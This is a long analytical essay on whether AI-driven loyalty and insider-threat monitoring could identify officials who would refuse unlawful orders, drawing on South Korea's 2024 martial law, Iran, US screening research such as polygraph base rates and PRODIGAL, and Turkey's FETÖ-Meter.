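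Defenders of monitoring can also reply that software could judge loyalty by what people do rather than what they say. In Leipzig, the best evidence of disloyalty was that half the members of some militia companies did not turn up. Software could look for absences, sudden sick notes, slow replies to orders and resignations from the party. Feigning enthusiasm is easier than passing these checks, which requires doing the work. Someone might be absent because of illness or fear of a thrown cobblestone, but a commander who needs people on the street that evening may not care about the reason.

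This is a strong reply, but such traces have limits too. Many appear only once people have begun to refuse. If attendance becomes the test, disloyal militia members can attend and do as little as possible. On 9 October the commanders had perhaps 20 minutes, between the first movement of the march and the call to the minister, to judge whether the riot police would attack a crowd larger than any they had faced. The officers' earlier behaviour could not have settled that, since it included both tears on 2 October and beatings on 7 October. Better information might also have made the commanders more cautious, because a commander who knows that half of the militia has stayed at home has another reason not to order an attack.

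## South Korea, December 2024: soldiers who stalled, and a monitoring service that took part

The order to attack never came in Leipzig, but in Seoul President Yoon Suk Yeol did give his order, declaring martial law on television at 10.27 pm on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. According to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*, lawmakers got past military and police blockades and voted unanimously to annul the decree. The vote took place at 1.01 am, and Yoon gave way at about 4.30, six hours after his declaration.

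The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Reluctance to follow orders therefore seems to have checked the president that night, even though the Defense Counterintelligence Command, which was responsible for monitoring the army's loyalty, took part on his side.

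### How far each officer went

Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers in the operation. Most of the evidence about individuals comes from testimony to parliament and the courts, and the witnesses had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant.

The stalling began before the special forces arrived. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who ran operations at the Capital Defense Command, controlled permission to fly over central Seoul. The special forces wanted to land helicopters at the Assembly but would not tell him why. He only applied the ordinary rules, withholding permission until army headquarters granted it, and this delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes.

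Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building at about 12.30 am. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon called him around then and told him to break down the door and bring out the people inside, because there were not yet enough for a vote. Yoon denied that he meant the lawmakers. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told the Constitutional Court that his commander gave him a similar order. Cho did not carry it out, and he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyeong-gi, a special forces battalion commander, testified that he never passed the order on to his soldiers.

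Cho and Kim Hyeong-gi both obeyed the order to deploy and balked only when they had to use force on elected politicians. Forethought credits "various commanders" with refusing orders and probably preventing a greater catastrophe. That description fits these middle-ranking officers better than it fits the generals, whom the courts have treated as participants. The table gives the main sentences from two trials in August and September 2026, as reported by Financial News (2026) and by 오 (2026) in the newspaper Hankyoreh (*법원 “군사력을 특정세력 정치적 이익에 써”…여인형 등에 중형 선고*).

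| Officer | Post in December 2024 | Sentence at first instance |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | 15 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Head of the 707th Special Mission Group | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 10 years |
| Lee Sang-hyun | Head of the 1st Airborne Brigade | 10 years |
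| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the special forces | 9 years |
| Kim Dae-woo | Head of investigations at the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 5 years |

Kwak's case shows how hard it is to sort these people into loyal and disloyal. He sent the troops but says he did not carry out the order to remove the lawmakers, and he went public within days. The court gave him the lightest sentence of the generals because he had confessed early.

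The judges in the September trial found that the generals had plotted with Yoon for at least two months. They relied partly on notes that Yeo and Lee Jin-woo had typed into their phones in October 2024, which mentioned detention facilities, a crowbar and blank rounds. The judges in Yoon's own trial had refused to treat Yeo's notes as proof of a plot, and concluded that Yoon made his decision only on 1 December. So two panels of judges disagreed about when these men became involved, even with the phones in evidence and the benefit of hindsight.

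### The service that watched the army

The Defense Counterintelligence Command began in 1977 as the Military Security Command, according to *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026). Officially, it caught spies and investigated breaches of national security. It also gathered intelligence on military personnel. There was no proper system to check its authority, and those in power often used it against political opponents.

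On the night of 3 December the defence minister told the command's officials to arrest 14 politicians, according to Daily Sabah's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for insurrection*. The 14 included the Assembly's speaker and Lee Jae Myung, who has since become president. The command also sent staff to the National Election Commission to investigate far-right groups' claims of election fraud.

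Some of the staff resisted. A week later a senior officer told parliament that the command's lawyers had objected to taking the commission's servers. Members of the teams sent there described hanging back instead of going in, and some ate instant noodles in a convenience store. The monitors were soldiers too, and their specialised training did not make them more willing to carry out an order they thought unlawful.

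Investigators who raided the command in the martial law case also found what look like blacklists. The Asia Business Daily reports that several of the command's officials described a list it kept after Yeo took charge in November 2023. The list recorded the hometowns and political leanings of serving and retired generals, and how close they were to the Democratic Party, then in opposition. The newspaper adds that the command used this information in its promotion reports. Another document named more than 30 military lawyers with supposed ties to one opposition politician, Choi Kang-wook.

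Prosecutors indicted Yeo over the blacklist on 14 August 2026. According to Financial News' *‘DCC Blacklist’ Yeo In-hyung* (2026), they allege that his staff screened generals between March and September 2024, assuming that the three commanders who would lead the martial law operation would keep their posts, and that he denied promotions to opponents of martial law. They also accuse him of ordering checks on about 25 military judges in October 2024 to find out their inclinations. Yeo says that a former defence minister ordered the screening document and that it had nothing to do with martial law. The former minister denies this, and the court has not yet ruled.

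If the prosecutors are right, the command was doing by hand much of what Nagawa fears AI will make easy. Personnel files and public records already contain hometowns, party ties and old postings. Software could compile these details for every officer in the army, including the colonels and lieutenant colonels on whom the operation depended.

Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, and a ruling on his appeal is due in January 2027. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and resisting arrest (ICTJ, *South Korea’s Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In November it also found martial law itself unconstitutional and unlawful (백, *'비상계엄 2년' 尹 남은 재판 8건…내란 항소심 내년 1월 선고*, 2026). On 4 December, in a case about drones flown into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext for martial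 law, an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 and Yeo's from 15 to 10 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

The defence ministry has broken up the command. *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) reports that one body now catches spies, another protects military secrets, and investigators elsewhere in the ministry handle national security crimes. The plan also abolished intelligence-gathering on military personnel and added an outside inspector general, a civilian compliance committee and regular reports to the National Assembly.

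The reorganization may not be enough. 서울신문's *하면 불법사찰, 안 하면 직무유기… 방첩 요원 ‘세평 수집’ 딜레마* (October 2026) reported that both new military security bodies could still collect reports on people's reputations because the rules on background checks were vague. The state also still held files on 590,000 reservists. The Ministry of National Defense had made a similar promise before, when its *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) announced an end to surveillance that violated human rights or had nothing to do with security. Armies will always need background checks on people who handle secrets, and an officer checking whether a general can be trusted can easily start asking how the general votes.

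### Why no file would have named Colonel Cho

If the ministry had used AI to read everything Colonel Cho wrote in November 2024, it would probably have found nothing, because nobody had yet asked him to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly. Under the rule V > p × L, he refuses an order when refusing is worth more to him than the punishment he expects. Suppose he expects a punishment worth 15 units for any refusal, and that refusing to guard a building is worth 2 to him and refusing to remove elected politicians is worth 40. He obeys the first order and refuses the second, though his character and his opinion of the president have not changed. A perfect record of obedience to ordinary orders shows only that V was below 15 for those orders.

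To measure V for the extraordinary order, the ruler would have to describe the order to the officer, which would reveal the plan. Yoon sounded out his generals at a dinner on 1 October 2024, where he spoke of the need for emergency powers. Two years later, the judges cited that dinner as evidence that the generals knew what he intended. Past behaviour is also little help, because South Korea had last been under martial law in 1981 and software had no recent cases to learn from about who refuses such orders.

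Even when an officer voiced an opinion beforehand, it was hard to predict what he would do. The screening document recorded that General Kang Ho-pil had objected to the push for martial law after a trip to Hawaii in July 2024 and said he meant to retire. Yet according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military ‘Blacklist’*, prosecutors have now indicted Kang for helping to carry it out by ordering the formation of regional martial law commands. If both the document and the indictment are accurate, Kang obeyed even though he had openly objected.

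Yeo and prosecutors similarly dispute the meaning of one of his notes, which recorded the "common opinion" of four commanders. Yeo testified that the four, including Kang, opposed martial law. Prosecutors read the note as an agreement to take part and think one of the initials stands for someone other than Kang, as 김 (2026) reports in *여인형 "메모에 'ㅈ'은 노상원 아닌 강호필…다 계엄 반대*. Yeo obviously has an interest in his reading, but a language model analyzing the commanders' messages would have faced the same ambiguity and could not have questioned the author in court.

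Some refusals were easier to foresee. Military lawyers are supposed to object to unlawful orders, and the command's lawyers did. The alleged checks on military judges suggest that somebody had anticipated such resistance. A ruler can predict it from a person's post, without AI, but will find it much harder to predict which of several hundred colonels will stop at a bridge.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups that draws on interviews with participants in Ghana, suggests a deeper reason for the difficulty. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers. Most want to avoid a fight inside the army and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters who seize a radio station and announce that they have won may make it true, because officers who believe them stop resisting. Singh calls this "making a fact". Singh's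 account resembles the threshold model, except that expectations about others can matter before anyone has visibly acted.

Yoon started with the advantages Singh associates with coups from the top, since he could give orders through the normal chain of command and speak to the whole country on television. But live video of lawmakers climbing fences reached the same audience, as President Erdoğan's video call on live television did during Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. After 1.01 am every officer knew that the Assembly had voted, and that every other officer knew it too, which no file from November could have included. On Singh's account, this shared knowledge changed what it was sensible to do, whatever an officer privately thought of Yoon.

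Defenders of monitoring can reasonably reply that software could detect refusal as it happens. Trackers on military vehicles would have shown Cho's reinforcements waiting at the bridge, and a program comparing movements with orders could have alerted headquarters within seconds. That would have made quiet stalling harder. But Yoon would still have had only about half an hour, between his call to Kwak and the vote, to find another officer near the Assembly willing to do what Cho would not.

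### The power of the people who do the watching

The military security service that later became South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command had led a coup in 1979. That October the head of the national intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead, and Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the military security service, took charge of the investigation. This service existed partly to prevent coups, but its wiretaps and powers of arrest made it unusually well equipped to stage one. On 12 December Chun used the investigation to arrest the army's chief of staff, and then took control of the army. His staff listened in on the telephone calls of generals who were trying to organise against him.

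A ruler can assign someone to check the people who do the monitoring. Prosecutors say that in November 2023 Yeo had his staff give the Presidential Security Service information on 59 people in the command's vetting office, including where they came from. Under such an arrangement, the president depends on his bodyguards to judge the vetting staff, and someone must also vet the bodyguards.

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI will shift this dependence to a small group of engineers, whom they call the "digital praetorians". The engineers' work is too technical for a ruler to evaluate. They decide which threats the system flags and what reaches the ruler, and they can alter both without anyone noticing. If a challenger marched on the capital, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could help without using force by delaying the alerts a few hours, and on 3 December 2024 a delay of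 one hour would have been enough.

Their evidence that such people have leverage comes mostly from Russia. When IT specialists began leaving after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. A regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them happy. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will rent their best AI from abroad, which gives foreign governments leverage over them. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the end of the month.

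This argument is more convincing about the ruler's dependence on engineers than about the engineers' power. The Russian concessions show that engineers are scarce, but a state might make similar concessions to scarce surgeons. Chun had soldiers and could arrest people. An engineer can cut off a ruler's information but needs an armed ally to replace him, and that ally has to solve Singh's coordination problem. The ruler can also have a second team build a rival system and compare the results, although this is another form of coup-proofing and duplicates work as usual. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects such systems to run themselves soon. If so, the ruler would depend less on a staff of engineers and more on whoever supplied the system.

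### When the forces do fire

Yoon's failure closely fits Lian's point about unreliable enforcers. He had enough information about the Assembly, since the session was on live television and he was telephoning the commanders himself, but he lacked people who would enter the chamber.

Iran's rulers did have such people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian wrote with Jason Anastasopoulos, describes how the government responded to the protests of 2022 by installing AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The article attributes the regime's survival to "extreme violence" rather than technology. Security forces used live ammunition, foreign Shia militias joined in, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

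Enough of them kept firing, and part of the reason may be that the foreign militias had few local ties, like the hired guards of earlier rulers. The Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army with its own militia and business interests, also had a great deal to lose. Soldiers in the two countries probably also had different expectations of the next government. A South Korean colonel could expect courts and a free press to judge him the following week, so he had a strong reason to avoid wrongdoing. A guardsman with a history of violence against protesters might expect the next government to punish him whatever he did that day, so refusing would gain him little.

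Monitoring may have helped too. The Guards have long had a counterintelligence service that watches their own members, and it could have removed waverers or frightened them into obeying. But the cameras that Lian and Anastasopoulos describe monitored civilians, and little is publicly known about what the service did before or during January. To separate its effect from those of conviction, money and fear of revenge, researchers would need two numbers that Iran has strong reasons to keep secret: how many guardsmen refused to fire and how many the service had already removed.

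## American screening for disloyal insiders: polygraphs, test datasets and AI

Iran keeps those numbers secret, but American agencies and researchers have published a good deal about their attempts to find disloyal staff. Most of this work concerns the insider threat, which is harm to an organization by someone with authorized access to it. People who do such harm, such as a spy in a weapons laboratory or an engineer who copies designs before joining a competitor, are very rare.

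### The arithmetic of rare traits

Let b be the base rate of disloyalty, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The test correctly flags a share b × d of the whole group and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Bayes' rule then gives the precision, the share of flagged people who really are disloyal:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific review, gives the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. Each takes a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. An agency can choose how suspicious the results must look before someone fails. The council gives the expected numbers for a sensitive setting and a strict one, and the rates in the table are calculated from them.

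| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

For the sensitive setting, the formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005. The test catches eight of the ten spies, but 200 loyal employees fail for each spy caught. The strict setting reduces that to about 20 loyal employees for each spy caught, but eight of the ten spies pass.

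Precision depends heavily on how common spies are among the people screened. The next table keeps the same detection and false-positive rates and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision, sensitive setting | Precision, strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% |

The National Research Council finds that the base rate, the share of spies among the people tested, matters far more than the test's accuracy or setting. It notes that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Testing all of them at the sensitive setting would have had an 80 per cent chance of catching that spy and would have failed about 16,000 other agents.

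The council's sensitive test flags one loyal employee in six. If 0.1 per cent of employees are spies, a test with the same 80 per cent detection rate would have to flag no more than one loyal employee in 1,250 for half of those flagged to be spies.

Doctors handle this problem by giving a second, more accurate test to everyone who fails the first. If the 1,606 employees who failed took another test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. That would raise precision only to 2.4 per cent. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because someone who was nervous during the first test may be nervous again. The council did not know of a more accurate follow-up test, so it advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate.

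### Why an inaccurate test may still deter

The council's table assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times in ten. The council thought that real screening was very unlikely to reach that level. The council drew on 57 studies, all of which involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Someone who has just staged a theft knows what the examiner is asking about, but an employee who hears "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know the answer. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying, and a spy may learn to control them.

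AI could make screening more accurate, but spies are so rare that even an accurate test would flag more loyal people than spies. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy by analysing facial movements, gaze and head position, though he says it would doubtless do worse outside the laboratory. Even if it kept a 98 per cent detection rate and a 2 per cent false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 20 loyal people for each spy in a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a spy.

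The council nevertheless thought polygraph screening probably deters some wrongdoing, because people believe it works. In *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*, George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who campaigns against polygraphs, told NewsNation that officials have used the tests since the 1990s to scare sources out of talking to reporters.

A test can deter people even if nearly everyone it flags is innocent. Suppose the colonel, who gains 10 from stalling and would lose 50 if punished, faces a test that detects stallers as well as the council's table assumes for spies, and the ruler punishes everyone who fails. At the sensitive setting, her chance of punishment is 80 per cent if she stalls and 16 per cent if she obeys. Stalling adds 0.64 × 50 = 32 to her expected loss, which is more than the 10 she would gain, so she obeys. At the strict setting, stalling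 adds only 9.8, so she stalls, even though someone flagged at that setting is ten times as likely to be guilty.

But the ruler has to punish about one employee in six, nearly all of them loyal. The council found the choice between false accusations and missed spies unacceptable for the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories depend on scientists who are hard to replace. A government willing to purge, such as Turkey's after 2016, may accept many more false accusations.

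### From activity logs to a ranked list

Software can monitor a whole workforce every day, while a polygraph examiner sees one person at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a trial of such software on real office workers. The contractor SAIC and four universities built the system, called PRODIGAL. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported the first results in 2013 in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*.

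Software on each work computer recorded the logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing of about 5,500 people at a company whose name remains secret. Each person generated about 1,000 records a day, or 5.5 million in total. PRODIGAL then used these records to summarise each person's day as a list of numbers, such as how many attachments they had sent, how many computers they had logged on to, and what share of their file activity involved removable drives. A retired American intelligence officer helped to choose what to count.

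Next, the system compared those numbers with a baseline. Copying 500 files is normal for an administrator who does it every day but unusual for a secretary doing it for the first time. PRODIGAL could compare a person's activity on a given day with their own activity on other days, with everyone else's on that date, or with their work group's. Ranking each day against the person's own other days worked best.

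The system then gave each day an anomaly score. Some of its methods looked for one unusual number, such as a jump in the use of removable drives, while others looked for unusual combinations. One of the combination methods created artificial days by choosing each number separately from the range seen in the real data, so that every number was plausible but the combination might make no sense. It learned to tell real days from artificial ones and gave high scores to real days that resembled the artificial ones.

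Finally, PRODIGAL ranked the days so that analysts could start at the top. Young, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, point out that if an analyst has time for only 50 cases, good hits must be in the top 50, regardless of how the rest are ranked.

### What PRODIGAL found

The company had no known spies or thieves, so a separate team led by CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote fictional stories about disloyal employees. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes how the team added records matching these stories to those of real users. In the main story of the first trial, three employees plotted by email and instant message to steal designs and start their own company. PRODIGAL's builders did not know the stories in advance.

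In September 2012, the 5,500 users produced roughly 120,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. Of these, 98 user-days, belonging to 13 users, contained planted activity. The table compares two of PRODIGAL's detectors, the general method that learned from artificial days and one that looked for a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal designs.

| User-days reviewed | Planted days found by the general detector | Planted days found by the ringleader detector |
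|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 500 | 3 | 43 |
| Top 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| Top 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

The general detector scored 0.970, close to perfect, on the same kind of accuracy index that the council used for the polygraph. Yet 48 of the 50 user-days it ranked highest were false alarms. To find 72 of the 98 planted days, an analyst would have had to review 5,000 user-days. The ringleader detector scored only 0.806 but was much more useful to an analyst with limited time, because the index gives equal weight to the whole ranking and such an analyst would review only the top of it.

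The ringleader detector did well because its designers had anticipated the kind of theft that occurred in the test. A detector for unusual web use did slightly worse than chance that month because the invented thieves hardly used the web. Such a system is therefore most useful against people whose behaviour someone has anticipated.

PRODIGAL later ran on 16 months of data with 54 planted cases based on 28 scenarios. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues combined the detectors into a single ranking that performed within 5 per cent of the best individual detector, which they could identify only afterwards. That is impressive, because a real security office cannot know in advance which detector will work best on the next case. But the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the true false-alarm rate, because nobody knew what the real employees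 had been doing. The first trial treated all of them as innocent.

The false alarms would be hard to manage in an army. If a force of 300,000 produced alerts at the rate needed to find those 72 days, its security service would have about 270,000 user-days to review each month. If each took one officer a working day, the service would need about 15,000 officers for the task. Software that could read the records behind each alert and dismiss the innocent ones would be very useful, and several research groups have tried to use language models for this.

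### Invented companies and language models

Few researchers can get a real company's records, so most test their software on invented ones. The usual choice is the CERT datasets, which Glasser and Lindauer describe in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). They simulated 500 days at a large organization. Each employee had friends, a place in the hierarchy, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and the program wrote the computer logs such a person might produce. When job satisfaction fell, for example, the employee became less punctual.

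They then added insiders who followed written scenarios. In one, an employee starts logging in after hours, copies data to a removable drive, uploads it to WikiLeaks and leaves. In another, an employee steals data while looking for a job with a competitor. In a third, a system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to everyone. In the other two, someone searches another person's computer and emails files home for three months, and an employee hit by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

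The versions differ greatly in how many insiders they contain. The last column of the table shows the results that the council's sensitive test would give for each version, with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 16 per cent.

| Version | Employees | Insiders | Base rate | Precision of the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 27% |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% | 21% |
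| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.125% | 0.6% |

A researcher who used version 4.2 would report a precision 44 times as high as one who ran the same test on version 6.2. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used these datasets and found that nearly half relied on version 4.2 and less than a quarter on 6.2. It calls the result a "performance bubble". Researchers also rarely reported the figure an agency would most need, which is how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider.

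Language models can read log entries as text, so they can use the wording of emails as well as their number. *Insight-LLM* (2025) tested this approach on versions 4.2 and 5.2, treating every recorded action as a separate case. Version 4.2 has 32.8 million actions, of which 7,316 are malicious, or about one in 4,500. The researchers trained their system on the records from 2010 and tested it on those from the first half of 2011. However, all the insiders follow a handful of scenarios, so a model can learn a scenario from one year and recognise it in the next, which would not work for real spies because they don't follow set scenarios.

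Other researchers have built new tests. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write artificial log messages, 1 per cent of which showed signs of an insider, and then to try to detect the suspicious ones. This avoids exposing anyone's real records, but language models may find it unusually easy to spot threats that other models invented. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) partly addresses this problem by having ordinary software decide what happens in the imaginary company, so that language models only write the prose. The ten models it tested were about equally good at choosing which cases deserved a closer look, but they fell into two clear tiers when they had to give a verdict.

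An agency would also want to know why a model had flagged somebody as a threat. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examined small language models trained on version 4.2. One of its findings about the explanations held up in only one of four repeat tests, three on retrained copies of a model and one on a different model. The reason an officer is given for an accusation might therefore depend on chance differences in how the model was trained.

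High scores on invented data are a poor guide to how well these systems would work in practice. The data contain too many insiders and are too tidy. Glasser and Lindauer admit that theirs were far cleaner than the real records DARPA's programme later used, which had faults they had not thought to simulate. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that software trained on such datasets often fails on live networks. It describes a more realistic simulation, called Chimera, in which language models simulate employees who attend meetings, send emails and in some cases attack the company.

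Some of the published scores may also be lower than current models could achieve. One of the models in the study of explanations had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a government could now use far more capable ones. A better model would probably dismiss more false alarms, but neither it nor more research on the same datasets could show that the invented insiders behave like real ones.

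### Spies, thieves and reluctant officers

These trials did not test whether the software could help a ruler find people who might refuse an order. It would probably be best at catching leakers, and one of the CERT scenarios already involves WikiLeaks. An official who copies an unlawful order for a journalist leaves much the same traces as a thief who copies designs, so an analyst could not tell from the logs whether the person acted from greed or conscience.

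Stalling leaves weaker traces because the evidence is what an official did not do, such as forward a file. *OrgForge-IT* includes a scenario that requires models to detect missing activity, so researchers have begun to work on this. But an official may have many innocent reasons for being slow.

A thief has to find and copy the files, and each step creates a record. But reluctance to obey an order that nobody has yet given may leave no trace, as Colonel Cho's case suggests. In a helpful comparison, Glasser and Lindauer write that invented census forms could show whether a machine reads handwriting correctly, but could hardly prove that it can tell the census-taker's state of mind from the writing.

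Some systems do try to detect attitudes. PRODIGAL had a detector for employees who sent angry or threatening messages at the same time as their other behaviour changed. Several of the studies that Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed used the CERT employees' personality profiles to adjust their suspicion scores. These methods look for discontent with an employer, which is a poor measure of political disloyalty. A soldier's feelings about his sergeant may not predict whether he would fire on a crowd.

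The choice of baseline could also hide disloyalty by many people at once, the kind a ruler fears most. Comparing everyone with their colleagues on the same day filters out changes that affect the whole office, such as a holiday. If half of a regiment began to stall on the same morning, stalling would look normal and the scores of those doing it would fall. Comparing people with their own past would reveal the change, but it would flag half the regiment at once, when arresting them would be most dangerous for the ruler.

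False positives are less of an obstacle to political screening than to catching spies, because political disloyalty can be much more common. Suppose that 30 per cent of soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. If a test could detect them as well as the council's sensitive test detects spies, 68 per cent of the soldiers it flagged would be ones who would refuse, so the usual objection that nearly everyone flagged is innocent would not apply. But few rulers could dismiss almost a third of their army. They would do better to identify the soldiers who would refuse first and lead others to follow, who may be only one in 100. At that rate, only 4.8 per cent of the soldiers flagged by the same test would be correctly identified.

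A ruler would also struggle to find out whether the test worked. Investigators eventually catch some spies and can check their earlier test results. But most soldiers never receive an order to fire on a crowd, so nobody learns which of them would have refused. Software trained on a list of officers the ruler had dismissed would predict whom the ruler distrusted, and some of the dismissed officers would have been loyal.

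### What American agencies do now

The US government has already replaced periodic checks of many trusted employees with continuous monitoring. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people who hold or apply for security clearances, used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which computers automatically check criminal, financial and other records, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. An official said in 2024 that if police arrest a clearance holder on a Friday, an analyst sees an alert on Monday morning and starts looking into it.

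The same agency said that it was finding potentially damaging information about holders of "secret" clearances seven years and one month sooner than before, and about holders of "top secret" clearances two years and seven months sooner. These figures do not measure how many of the alerts concerned people who were a real danger. An analyst can check whether an arrest happened, which is not possible with an anomaly score, but an arrest for an offense such as drunk driving is still weak evidence of disloyalty.

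In September 2023 the Air Force signed a $44 million deal with Cogility, a Californian software company, to develop a system for finding potential insider threats among people with access to classified data. Munoz writes in *USAF maturing AI-enabled counterintelligence, insider threat capability* that the system tracks "psychosocial and behavioural observations" of service members and contractors, and that a human analyst reviews the results. The company's chief operating officer conceded that human behaviour is very difficult to predict. MeriTalk reported that the head of DCSA's insider-threat centre has also stressed human involvement in its use of AI.

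A human reviewer is an effective safeguard when there is something to check, such as a bank record or a copied file. If the only evidence is a high score for unusual behaviour, the reviewer may have little reason to reject the score, and thousands of alerts would leave little time to look for one.

DCSA has also studied whether eye movements can reveal lies. It started with EyeDetect, a commercial system that films people's eyes as they answer questions on a screen and gives them a credibility score. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing EyeDetect on people in specialised training, with mixed results. DCSA then asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to develop a decision algorithm that the government would own, and Congress added $3 million for the research in the 2023 fiscal year. Budget documents for 2026 still mention collecting data in the field but list no new money. Biometric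 Update found nothing in the main clearance directives authorising officials to use such scores to decide who keeps a clearance.

The Pentagon's plans for the polygraph have been less clear. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reported on 5 October that the department had been preparing AI tools in July to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements. Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told Sternstein that such tools lacked scientific support. When she asked the Pentagon about these criticisms, DCSA replied that its active research for "Modernizing Polygraph" did not use generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out analysing facial expressions, fleeting "micro-expressions" and voices, though the department would monitor these technologies for possible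 later use.

The reply covered only that one project and did not address other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. For loyalty monitoring, this omission matters more than anything the agency ruled out. A polygraph or a camera pointed at someone's eyes requires the person to sit for a test, but a program that looks for deception in writing could search years of emails the government already holds without their writers knowing.

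## Turkey's scoring of its officers after the 2016 coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow the government. Soldiers occupied the Bosphorus bridges, rebels bombed parliament, and about 250 people died before the attempt collapsed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States, whose movement denies any involvement. The government calls the movement FETÖ, short for Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation. The navy built a scoring system, the FETÖ-Meter, to find its members among officers. A high enough score led to dismissal, whereas the National Research Council advised that a failed polygraph should lead only to an investigation.

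### How the score worked

Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who headed the navy's personnel department, designed the scoring system as an Excel spreadsheet. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, gives the fullest account. It draws on a scoring card that a pro-government journalist published in 2018 and that Yaycı confirmed as authentic. The card had 58 main criteria. Yaycı later spoke of 97, with about 290 sub-criteria, and the state news agency reported that the list had begun with 29.

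The FETÖ-Meter was a scoring sheet. People chose the facts and decided how many points each was worth, without using machine learning to estimate from past cases how strongly each fact predicted membership.

| Area | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Private life | Marrying within six months, after a short engagement or none | 0.05 |
| Private life | Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Career | Early promotion | 0.1 to 0.3 |
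| Career | High marks from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Career | Taking part in the coup attempt, or suspicion of it | 1.8 to 3 |
| Associations | Account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement | 0.05 to 2 |
| Associations | Using or downloading the messaging app ByLock | 4 |
| Relatives | A relative with an account at Bank Asya | 0.001 to 1 |
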